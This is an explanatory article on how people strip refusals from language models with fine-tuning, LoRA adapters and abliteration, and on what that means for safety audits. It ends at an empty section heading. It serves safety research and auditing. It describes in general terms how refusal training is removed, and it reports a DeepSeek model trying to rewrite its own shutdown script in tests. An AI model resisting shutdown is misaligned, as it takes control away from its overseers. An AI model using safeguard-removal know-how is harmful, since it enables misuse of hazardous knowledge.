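# Components that remove refusals from AI models, and what they mean for safety audits

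## Refusal, hazardous knowledge and what an audit tests

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Most developers also train their models to decline requests they judge harmful, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Researchers call this trained behavior refusal.

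People who hold a copy of a model can remove its refusals. They can retrain it slightly, load a small file of changes on top of it, or edit it so that the refusal direction (a pattern in its internal activity strongly linked to refusing) no longer takes effect. Any such change is a refusal-removing component. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) refers to thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. The intact model is the model as its developer released it, and the stripped model is the same model without its refusals.

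The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review, by insiders or an independent party, of whether a system complies with the relevant standards. Audits of language models commonly include sending the model harmful requests and measuring the share it answers, called its compliance rate. Auditors usually test the intact model. How useful their result is after someone removes the model's refusals depends a good deal on what the model had learned before refusal training.

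### How a model learns, and then learns to refuse

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. Training adjusts these weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights until the model predicts them well. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. To predict virology papers well, a model has to learn a fair amount of virology, whether or not its developer wanted that. The result of pretraining is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not behave reliably.

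Post-training comes next and uses far less computing power. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards outputs that people prefer. Models mostly learn to refuse at this stage, from examples in which the good answer to a harmful request is to decline. This training acts on what the model writes, and nothing in it removes what the model already knows. A model can therefore write "I can't help with that" while everything it learned about virology stays in its weights.

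Besides this argument from how training works, there is some evidence from inside the models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took pairs of true and false statements, such as which country a city lies in. They copied internal activity from the model's reading of the true statement into its reading of the false one, and noted where this moved the model's verdict towards "true". This gives a rough map of where the model represents a fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The refusal direction, by contrast, differed between the two versions. Post-training also added new representations of knowledge beside the old ones, since activity copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying the other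 way often failed. The study tested harmless facts and small models.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stronger version of this view from Jain and colleagues (2023), who held that later training usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". Casper and O'Brien also say, in a later survey of open problems, that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

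*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge. It tested two models of eight billion weights on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that experts wrote as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Each model was given the questions once as multiple choice and several times as open questions, and the questions were sorted by how often the model refused the open version. The models chose the right option about as often on questions they mostly refused as on questions they never refused. So the models had the knowledge even when they refused, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from a model's WMDP score about whether it would refuse. This evidence comes mostly from Llama, which refused about 10% of the time, while Alibaba's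 Qwen3-8B refused little more than 1%.

Refusal may depend partly on the hazardous knowledge it is meant to withhold. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers varied how much hazardous knowledge a model retained, over 25 training runs. Models that retained more tended to refuse hazardous questions while answering harmless ones on neighbouring topics, whereas models that retained less refused the two at more similar rates. The correlation was moderate (0.54). If it holds up, selective refusal is, if anything, a sign that a model retains hazardous knowledge.

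### Open weights and adapters

A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests to it over the internet. The developer can screen those requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. According to Bengio and colleagues, open release lets researchers inspect the model, small organisations adapt it to a minority language or a medical task, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open release also makes safeguards easier to remove, and it is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. A separate filter that the developer ships with the model gives little protection, because the user can switch it off. Any lasting protection therefore has to be built into the weights, although the user can change those too.

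Changing them all is expensive for a large model, which is why adapters exist. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user loads on top of a model to alter its behaviour. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a way to save memory and storage. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Each matrix W multiplies the list of numbers x that reaches it and passes on the result, Wx. Ordinary retraining may alter every entry of W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

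W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W, and the two can be added entry by entry. The number r is the rank of the adapter. It is small, and it limits how varied the change can be: whatever input arrives, BA can shift the output only along r independent directions. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA, which one can fold into B.)

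The full matrix holds d × k numbers and the adapter holds r × (d + k), as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also states. With a rank of 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while its adapter holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. The share can be much smaller for a whole model, because an adapter may leave most matrices unchanged. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file they had to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

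A user can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another, or permanently add BA to W. The merged model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed.

### What a test of W leaves out

For an input x, the adapted matrix W' returns Wx + BAx. An auditor who tests the released model sees only behaviour that comes from the first term. The adapter that produces the second term may not exist yet, or may be in a file the auditor has never seen. The same W can be combined with an adapter that improves the model's legal drafting or one that ends its refusals, so tests of W, however many, do not directly measure W'.

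Tests of the original model can give indirect evidence about the adapted one. The adapted weights are the original weights W plus a small change, so what W encodes remains available to the adapted model. Measurements of the model's knowledge are therefore likely to hold after the change. If an auditor measured only what the model will write, the results may reflect the refusals that the change removes.

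Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that developers of leading open-weight models typically ran safety tests only on the release version, with its refusals intact. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025 and found tests of deliberately modified versions for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some of the other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

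Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Whether a model has it and whether the model refuses to share it are separate questions.

| Hazardous knowledge | Refusal | What a harmful request brings | What happens if someone removes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A refusal | The model gives hazardous answers |
| Present | Absent | A hazardous answer | Nothing changes |
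| Absent | Present | A refusal | The model gives empty or wrong answers |
| Absent | Absent | An empty or wrong answer | Nothing changes |

A model gives a hazardous answer only when it has the relevant knowledge and does not refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply a model's WMDP accuracy by its compliance rate. They call the difference in this product between the model with refusals removed and the intact model the safety gap.

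If an audit only counts refusals, a model that has hazardous knowledge and one that lacks it can get the same perfect score. The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show which kind of model produced it, because models also decline questions when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 matched sets of prompts in six models. Both kinds shifted the models' internal activity in largely the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the point of closest agreement, where 1 would mean identical. They differed mainly in the later stages of processing.

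Separate audits of a model and an adapter can also miss a danger that appears only when the two are combined. Suppose one team tests a model that has learned hazardous biology, and it refuses every request. A second team tests an adapter by loading it onto a model that has learned little biology. That model now answers every request, but the answers are useless, so the team concludes that the adapter is harmless. Both teams truthfully report that they obtained nothing dangerous. But if the adapter is loaded onto the first model and works there, that model will give hazardous answers. To work there, the adapter has to fit the model's matrices, and its effect has to carry over. Fit alone is a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without hazardous biology in their training text, all with the same architecture, so an adapter that fits one of them fits the others.

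Real models are messier than the table. Knowledge comes in degrees and varies by topic, and so does refusal.

### Removing a refusal and teaching a capability

A change to a model's weights can remove a safeguard or add a harmful capability. Removing refusals makes a model answer questions it previously refused, but the answers will be bad if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Such a model must also be trained on the subject to give good answers.

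Teaching a model hazardous knowledge appears to be much harder than removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text on biology with dangerous uses, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have generally failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The models were small, and the test covered only one field and measured knowledge of it by a proxy. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of training steps may still cost an attacker very little money, and that it is unclear how much the need for suitable training text would hinder an attack.

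A low score on a knowledge test does not prove that hazardous knowledge is absent. Developers sometimes try to suppress such knowledge after pretraining, and a model treated this way can score as low as one that was never trained on the material. In the same experiments, further training on unrelated text soon restored the suppressed knowledge but did not teach the filtered models the material. An intact model with a low score may therefore still belong in the top half of the table.

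A prompt can also supply knowledge that the weights lack. O'Brien's filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. How much this matters is debatable, since a person who can find the passage can also read it.

An auditor can partly distinguish the removal of refusals from a gain in knowledge by running a knowledge test on both the modified model and the original. If the compliance rate has jumped but the knowledge score is unchanged, the modification probably removed refusals and little else. A higher knowledge score suggests that the model learned something new or regained suppressed knowledge. A single fine-tune can do all of these things, and an auditor can't tell which it did from the label "uncensored" on a download page.

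## What is known about the components that remove refusals

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) applies the label "uncensored" to any technique that deliberately removes the safety guardrails from a released open-weight model. The main techniques are fine-tuning, adapters and edits to the refusal direction. People also merge uncensored models with other models to improve abilities such as reasoning, so one download can derive from several models.

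### Fine-tunes, adapters and edits

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmful examples is enough to undo refusal training, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken it (both described in Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). A model can therefore lose some of its refusals without anyone intending it.

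An auditor receives an uncensored fine-tune as a complete model, and any of its weights may have changed. An auditor who also has the original can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ and by how much, but the resulting list of numbers is very long and does not show what the fine-tuning was for.

An adapter is easier to recognise as an addition because it usually comes as a small separate file. An auditor can see from the file the adapter's rank and which matrices it alters, but has to load it onto a model to learn what it does. Once somebody merges the adapter into the model, its only trace is that each altered matrix differs from the original by a matrix whose rank is at most the adapter's rank.

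Editing the refusal direction, known as abliteration, also produces a complete model with no extra file. Arditi and colleagues describe the edit to the weights as a rank-one change, the simplest kind that can be made to a matrix. The edited model's weights can therefore look much like those of a model with a small, harmless adapter merged into it.

This resemblance makes automatic detection harder. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) combined two signals, one from a model's internal activity and one from the difference between its weights and the original's. The combined score ranked a stripped model as more suspicious than one that still had its refusals about 95% of the time. On held-out model families, it classified 89% of models correctly, averaged over the two classes. The activity signal missed some edits, and the weight signal raised false alarms over harmless low-rank changes.

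Such checks require access to the weights. An auditor who can only send requests to a stripped model through an app may find that it answers them, but can't tell which kind of component removed its refusals.

### One direction in thirteen models

While a model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and the activity can contain more or less of it. Arditi and colleagues derived the refusal direction from the difference between chat models' average activity on harmful requests and their average activity on harmless ones. They did this for 13 models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

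In each model, one direction was enough to control refusal. Removing it from the model's activity sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models start refusing harmless requests too. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous.

How far refusals fell depended on the test conditions. In a second test, the edited Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests when it was given its developer's standing safety instructions, and 62.9% when it wasn't. For Qwen 7B, the instructions made little difference. The 4.4% figure would reassure an auditor, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such instructions out.

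Removing refusals left most of the knowledge covered by general tests intact, which suggests that a model's refusals and its knowledge are at least partly separate. Arditi and colleagues gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, before and after the edit. For the largest model in each family, the score changed by between +0.1 and −1.4 points. MMLU is not a test of hazardous knowledge, though, and a general score could hide a loss in one narrow field.

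Epifantsev and colleagues came closer to answering that question with WMDP. When they removed the refusal direction while a model answered the multiple-choice questions, its choices stayed essentially the same. This is limited evidence, because the multiple-choice format had already made the direction nearly inactive, leaving little to remove. When Llama was asked the questions in open form, which it mostly refused, its activity had a similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. With answer options attached, the same questions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. The experiment still suggests that the direction carries no part of the answer itself.

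Other researchers distinguish refusal from a model's ability to recognise harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still register a request as harmful after its refusal has been suppressed.

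The separation is imperfect. The edited models in Arditi's study consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. Part of the drop may occur because the test includes stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse. An imprecise estimate of the refusal direction may also contribute. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found other refusal directions whose removal caused a 40% smaller drop on the same test.

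Removing refusals can also change a model's behavior in tasks where refusal plays no part. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) had Gemma and Qwen models bet repeatedly on whether something would go up or down. The intact models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing. After the edit to remove refusals, the Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and the Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words of uncertainty, but expressed confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The edit may therefore change how a model uses its knowledge even if the knowledge itself stays the same, and an auditor can't assume that the change will be the same in every model.

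### One mechanism or several

Arditi and colleagues called their result "an existence proof" and wrote that the meaning of the direction remained unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Most later researchers accept that one direction can control refusal, but question whether this means refusal is a single thing.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal in the same model, as well as "cones" of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions also works. Removing one direction can change how active another is in later stages of processing, even if the two are at right angles and so look unrelated. The team therefore used a stricter test of separateness, under which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected. Several refusal directions passed. These results are consistent with the 2024 experiments, which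 showed that removing one direction is enough but did not show that it was the only one that would work.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. In a Gemma model, the directions for any two kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly unrelated.

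Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, however: the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones along with them. What differed was the manner of refusing. Some directions brought out talk of illegality, others expressions of confusion or reminders that the model is not human. (At the strengths for which the team gives its main results, most models refused nearly everything, so differences in how often they refused would be hard to see. The team reports the same overall pattern at weaker strengths.)

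The kinds of refusal differed more clearly when the direction for safety refusals was removed. Refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if to a person. Removing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds together weakened every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of internal features and that each kind also has features of its own.

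Two other studies found a large overlap between kinds of refusal. Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise refusals from a model's internal activity. A classifier trained on safety refusals also picked out refusals due to ignorance, with an accuracy of 80% to 86%. A classifier trained on refusals due to ignorance picked out safety refusals with an accuracy of only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%, so refusals due to ignorance seem to involve something that safety refusals don't. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied questions that were ambiguous, unanswerable or harmful. Each kind of question had its own direction, but intervening on one direction also changed how often the model declined the other kinds. Their main model had only four billion weights.

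Some of the disagreement is about whether to count refusal as one behaviour or several. A single direction can turn refusal up or down, which makes it look like one behaviour, but its geometry and what remains after removal make it look like a family of related behaviours. Both descriptions remain in use. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, still attributes refusal to a single direction "to first order".

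Other factual questions remain open. One is whether the separate directions are distinct mechanisms, as Wollschläger and colleagues hold, or different mixtures of the same parts, as Joad and colleagues suggest. Another is where refusal comes from. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, which suggests that it formed almost entirely during post-training. The model's moral representations kept a similarity of about 0.76 through the same training. But Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse fairly often, and that refusal directions from post-trained models also work in them. These findings suggest that post-training mostly strengthens something already present.

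Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can settle on a refusal while reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave four open models up to 1,946 requests, had each model write several chains of reasoning per request, and then drew several answers from each chain. Answers to the same request varied much less when they came from the same chain, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses. In one small model, on requests where the reasoning was decisive, the first few sentences of reasoning often determined the outcome. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape more gradually.

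Removing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply more, but it worked less reliably than in models that answer at once. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. This qualifies the 2024 account, in which removing refusal caused almost no loss of ability. Tests of an intact reasoning model could therefore overstate what an edited version can do. The study looked only at this kind of edit, so a fine-tune or an adapter may not cause the same loss. Nearly all the work that complicates the single-direction account used models of 20 billion weights or fewer, and whether such findings carry over to other models is a separate question.

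### When a model neither refuses nor complies

Some responses are neither refusals nor answers, so refusal is not a single switch, and an auditor cannot get the compliance rate by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, suppressed internal features linked to refusal in Gemma-2-9B and had another language model sort the responses. One category was deflection, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request without openly refusing. On questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are, open refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of responses after suppression were neither, so the model still disclosed little.

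The same thing happened much less on harmful requests. Open refusals fell from 100% to 70%, and most of the responses that replaced them were neither refusals nor deflections. The study tested one model with 20 prompts of each type, which is enough to show that deflection occurs but not how common it is.

In the same experiment, the measured refusal rate depended heavily on the method of counting. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases found refusals in 100% of responses to questions about the model before the change and 35% after it. The judging model still classed 90% of the later responses as refusals or deflections. Phrase searches are common in this field because they take little compute and are repeatable. Arditi and colleagues used one alongside a second model that judged whether each response was harmful. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), about 10% of refusals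 are implicit, and a phrase search can easily miss those.

A change that weakens refusal can also damage the model's writing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a more compliant character. They sorted its responses to 313 harmful requests into refusals, real compliance, and text that was incoherent or leaked only fragments. They also scored the responses with StrongREJECT, a widely used automatic grader of harmful answers.

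| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| Real compliance | 1.0% | 42.2% |
| Incoherent or fragmentary text | 1.6% | 56.2% |
| StrongREJECT score | 1.3% | 7.0% |

An auditor who looked only at refusals would estimate compliance at 98.4%, more than twice the true figure, while one who relied on the StrongREJECT score would think the model was still largely safe.

Errors of this size affect the safety gap, which Dombrowski and colleagues calculate from WMDP accuracy and compliance. If the model in the table answered 60% of WMDP questions correctly, its effective dangerous capability would be 59% (0.6 × 0.984) with compliance at 98.4%, but 25% with compliance at 42.2%.

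Finer labels avoid part of the problem. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) first checks whether a response gives usable help towards the harmful goal, regardless of any warnings or apologies. A response that gives no such help counts as a refusal only if it openly declines or steers the user to something safe. Repetitive or unclear text counts as neither help nor refusal, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. Vague answers are still hard to label. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes "partial compliance", in which a model offers general information that nobody could act on, without saying that it is holding anything back. A phrase search would record that as compliance.

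If refusals on safety grounds share a direction with refusals due to ignorance, removing that direction may also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know. Itai and colleagues saw this effect in their small models. The modified model might then invent an answer where the original would have declined, and anyone counting refusals would mistake the invention for dangerous compliance. The opposite error is also possible, because a component that removes one kind of refusal may leave another in place. Khindkar and Povarova therefore recommend reporting results separately for each kind of refusal.

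## The case for auditing a model as if its refusals were gone

On one view, an auditor of an open-weight model should mainly ask what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Casper and colleagues hold that assessing the real-world risks of open models requires testing modified versions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) would judge a model by what a well-resourced person could extract from its weights, rather than by how it behaves on release. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so the view isn't confined to people who oppose open release.

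The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If the weights of a capable model are public, somebody will remove its refusals.
2. The developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them.
3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, or stop them.
4. The time before release is therefore the developer's last good chance to act on a test result, and the test should cover the model that people will be able to make from the weights.

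### How well the steps hold

People can be expected to remove refusals, since thousands of text models with their refusals removed already exist. People also modify open models for clearly harmful purposes. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

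A model's size limits how many people can run a version stripped of its refusals more than it prevents anyone from making one. Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, needs at least 2 terabytes of memory on specialised chips, or 600 gigabytes in compressed form, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Few individuals own anything like that. Tse and colleagues accept that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but add that one skilled team can strip a model and publish the result for everyone else. Those people would still need to own the hardware or rent it from a company.

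Whether people will use stripped models to cause a catastrophe is a separate question. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not yet happened, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong, because the absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of models already released, though much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

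The claim that release is irreversible is the best-supported part of the argument. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A developer that stops distributing an open-weight model can at most make it harder to find.

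The lack of monitoring is nearly as clear. Tse and colleagues can suggest only indirect signs of misuse for open models, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed models and modified versions that people post publicly. These signs may reveal a new kind of misuse but not who is doing it.

If all this is right, the developer has to test early. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important. The developer should also test a stripped model, because tests of the intact model establish only a minimum for the harm that the weights could enable. Casper and colleagues also worry about incentives, since a developer can get good results with superficial safeguards if nobody tests modified versions.

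Tests of the intact model are still useful because many people will use it as released. Some of them will be children or people in crisis, whose safety depends on how the model ordinarily behaves.

Testers also have to decide how far to go. One option is to remove the refusals and change nothing else, which approximates what a person gets by downloading an uncensored version. Another is to train the model further in a dangerous field, as OpenAI did in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, where it tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This is closer to what a skilled and well-funded team could achieve. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under hostile retraining a necessary step before open release, though their framework covers only models near the frontier, with lighter checks for weaker ones. Auditors who write "safeguards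 removed" in a report should specify which kind of test they ran.

### Closed models

Closed models can lose their refusals too. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways. Users can find prompts that get around the refusals, customers can retrain the model through a fine-tuning service, and outsiders or employees can steal the weights. In early 2025, Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the training data, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove.

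The four-step argument applies only partly to fine-tuning services. A customer may well remove the refusals, but the weights stay with the provider, which can watch how the customer uses the model and withdraw access. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) therefore ranks the risk of such services above that of ordinary access and below that of open release. (The company runs one itself.)

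Theft is different because the developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a downloaded one. The whole argument then applies, discounted by the chance that a theft succeeds. Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models might help someone create a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that these included tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The monitoring would not cover a stolen copy. To decide how much to spend on guarding the weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards.

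Tse and colleagues, by contrast, think an auditor can assess a closed model as its provider intends it to run, with refusals and monitoring in place, although they concede that fine-tuning services can override safeguards. Their position is reasonable if the provider has good security, but an auditor can't determine that by testing the model's refusals.

### Reporting results from before and after

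Bowen and colleagues propose that developers of leading models, open or closed, report test results for each model with and without its safety measures. For a closed model, those measures include any filters around it. The version without them, called the "pre-mitigation" model, refuses nothing. Developers often teach helpfulness and refusal together, so training may not produce a pre-mitigation model along the way. In that case the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version specially for the tests.

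The pair of results supports decisions that neither result supports alone:

| Without safety measures | With safety measures | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer as a service or release openly |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to deploy, but better safeguards are needed before a more capable model |
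| Dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted service; keep the weights closed and guard them |
| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any deployment |

For an open release, the left-hand column does most of the work.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four closed models from 2024. They had no access to versions without refusals, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP, which the intact models almost never refused. They then measured compliance on 39 open questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the open questions, while GPT-4o complied with 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about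 as rarely as o1 but scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, at 55% and 45%.

If a score above 60% counts as dangerous, then o1 might be safe as a restricted service, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards first, and the other two might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the four is too dangerous. The test can't determine what the limit should be, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration. The test also has only 39 questions, so a single answer changes the compliance rate by 2.6 percentage points.

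### What developers have tested

According to Bowen, OpenAI came closest to the proposal in early 2025. Its o1 report described the tests and compared results from before and after safety measures. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not define the term or report the same tests with safety measures on. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, mostly tested models that still had their safeguards.

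A label such as "without guardrails" can mislead. Meta used that phrase for some of its cybersecurity tests, yet the models in them kept refusing. A tester who doesn't check for leftover refusals may mistake them for a lack of ability and underestimate the model. Checking for damage also matters, because a crude edit to remove refusals can impair the model and lower its score.

Casper and colleagues reviewed language models released between January and October 2025 and found tests under hostile retraining only for gpt-oss. At least one developer has since run similar tests. Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do with its safeguards removed. It also ran a fine-tuning study to draw out worst-case capabilities, and four outside organisations tested the model. The company concluded that Inkling was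 unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

This is a real precedent, but it has limits. Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling is not among the most capable models, so it is debatable whether it counts as a frontier release. The comparison with existing open models measures only added risk. If those models are already dangerous, a new one can pass while being just as dangerous, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

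The model card also shows how little an auditor can learn about capability from a test of refusals. It gives safety scores on StrongREJECT for Inkling and eight other leading models, open and closed, and all nine fall between 98.0% and 99.8%. On HLE, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the same models range from 26.6% to 53.3%. The card gives no scores for the variants without refusals, only a general conclusion.

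Chinese developers are moving in the same direction. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 under which a model approved for its online service needs a separate approval before its weights are released. The policy also requires DeepSeek to test every planned open-weight model without the online service's safeguards, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. In tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation that co-wrote the framework with Z.AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. But switching off these outer safeguards leaves the refusals in the weights, so the policy does not require testing a model with its refusals removed.

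Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A schedule like this leaves time to test a version of the model with its refusals removed while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that there are too many ways to alter a model to test them all. Hostile retraining alone can vary in its data, length and method, and Casper and colleagues say that testing every possibility would take a prohibitive amount of computing. They also note that safeguards which survive some attacks fail against others, so a developer can't generalise from one attack. But an auditor still learns more from a few good attempts than from none. A single attempt can cost little, perhaps tens of dollars, although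 the dangerous-capability tests that follow may cost far more. Testing on a limited budget can't prove that a model is safe. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating every result as a lower bound on what the model can do and leaving a margin.

A related objection is that one convincing argument for safety should be enough, so a developer who shows that a model lacks dangerous capabilities shouldn't have to test its refusals as well. Bowen and colleagues answer that the second test shows whether the safeguards will be ready when a more capable model needs them. This is a good reason for a company to run both tests, but a weaker reason for an auditor to demand both before an open release, where the finding about capability, unlike one about refusals, could be enough by itself.

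The tests can also create a risk, because the developer has to make a model without refusals and somebody might steal it. Bowen and colleagues reply that strict security and restricted access can manage this. How convincing that is depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. If it later does, a thief gains little more than early access. If it decides to keep the model closed because of the test results, the copy without refusals becomes one of its most sensitive files. Versions with extra training in biology or cybersecurity are a greater worry, because they may have abilities that the released model lacks.

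Publishing the results raises a similar problem, because detailed scores could point malicious users to the models most worth stripping. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish only whether a model crossed a set threshold and give the details in confidence to a government institute, which would write a public summary. Outsiders could then check very little. Meta said of Llama 3.1 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but did not make clear whether it had tested the model with or without safety measures. A company could state which version it tested and how often that version still refused without helping an attacker much.

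## The case that removing refusals adds little danger and has legitimate uses

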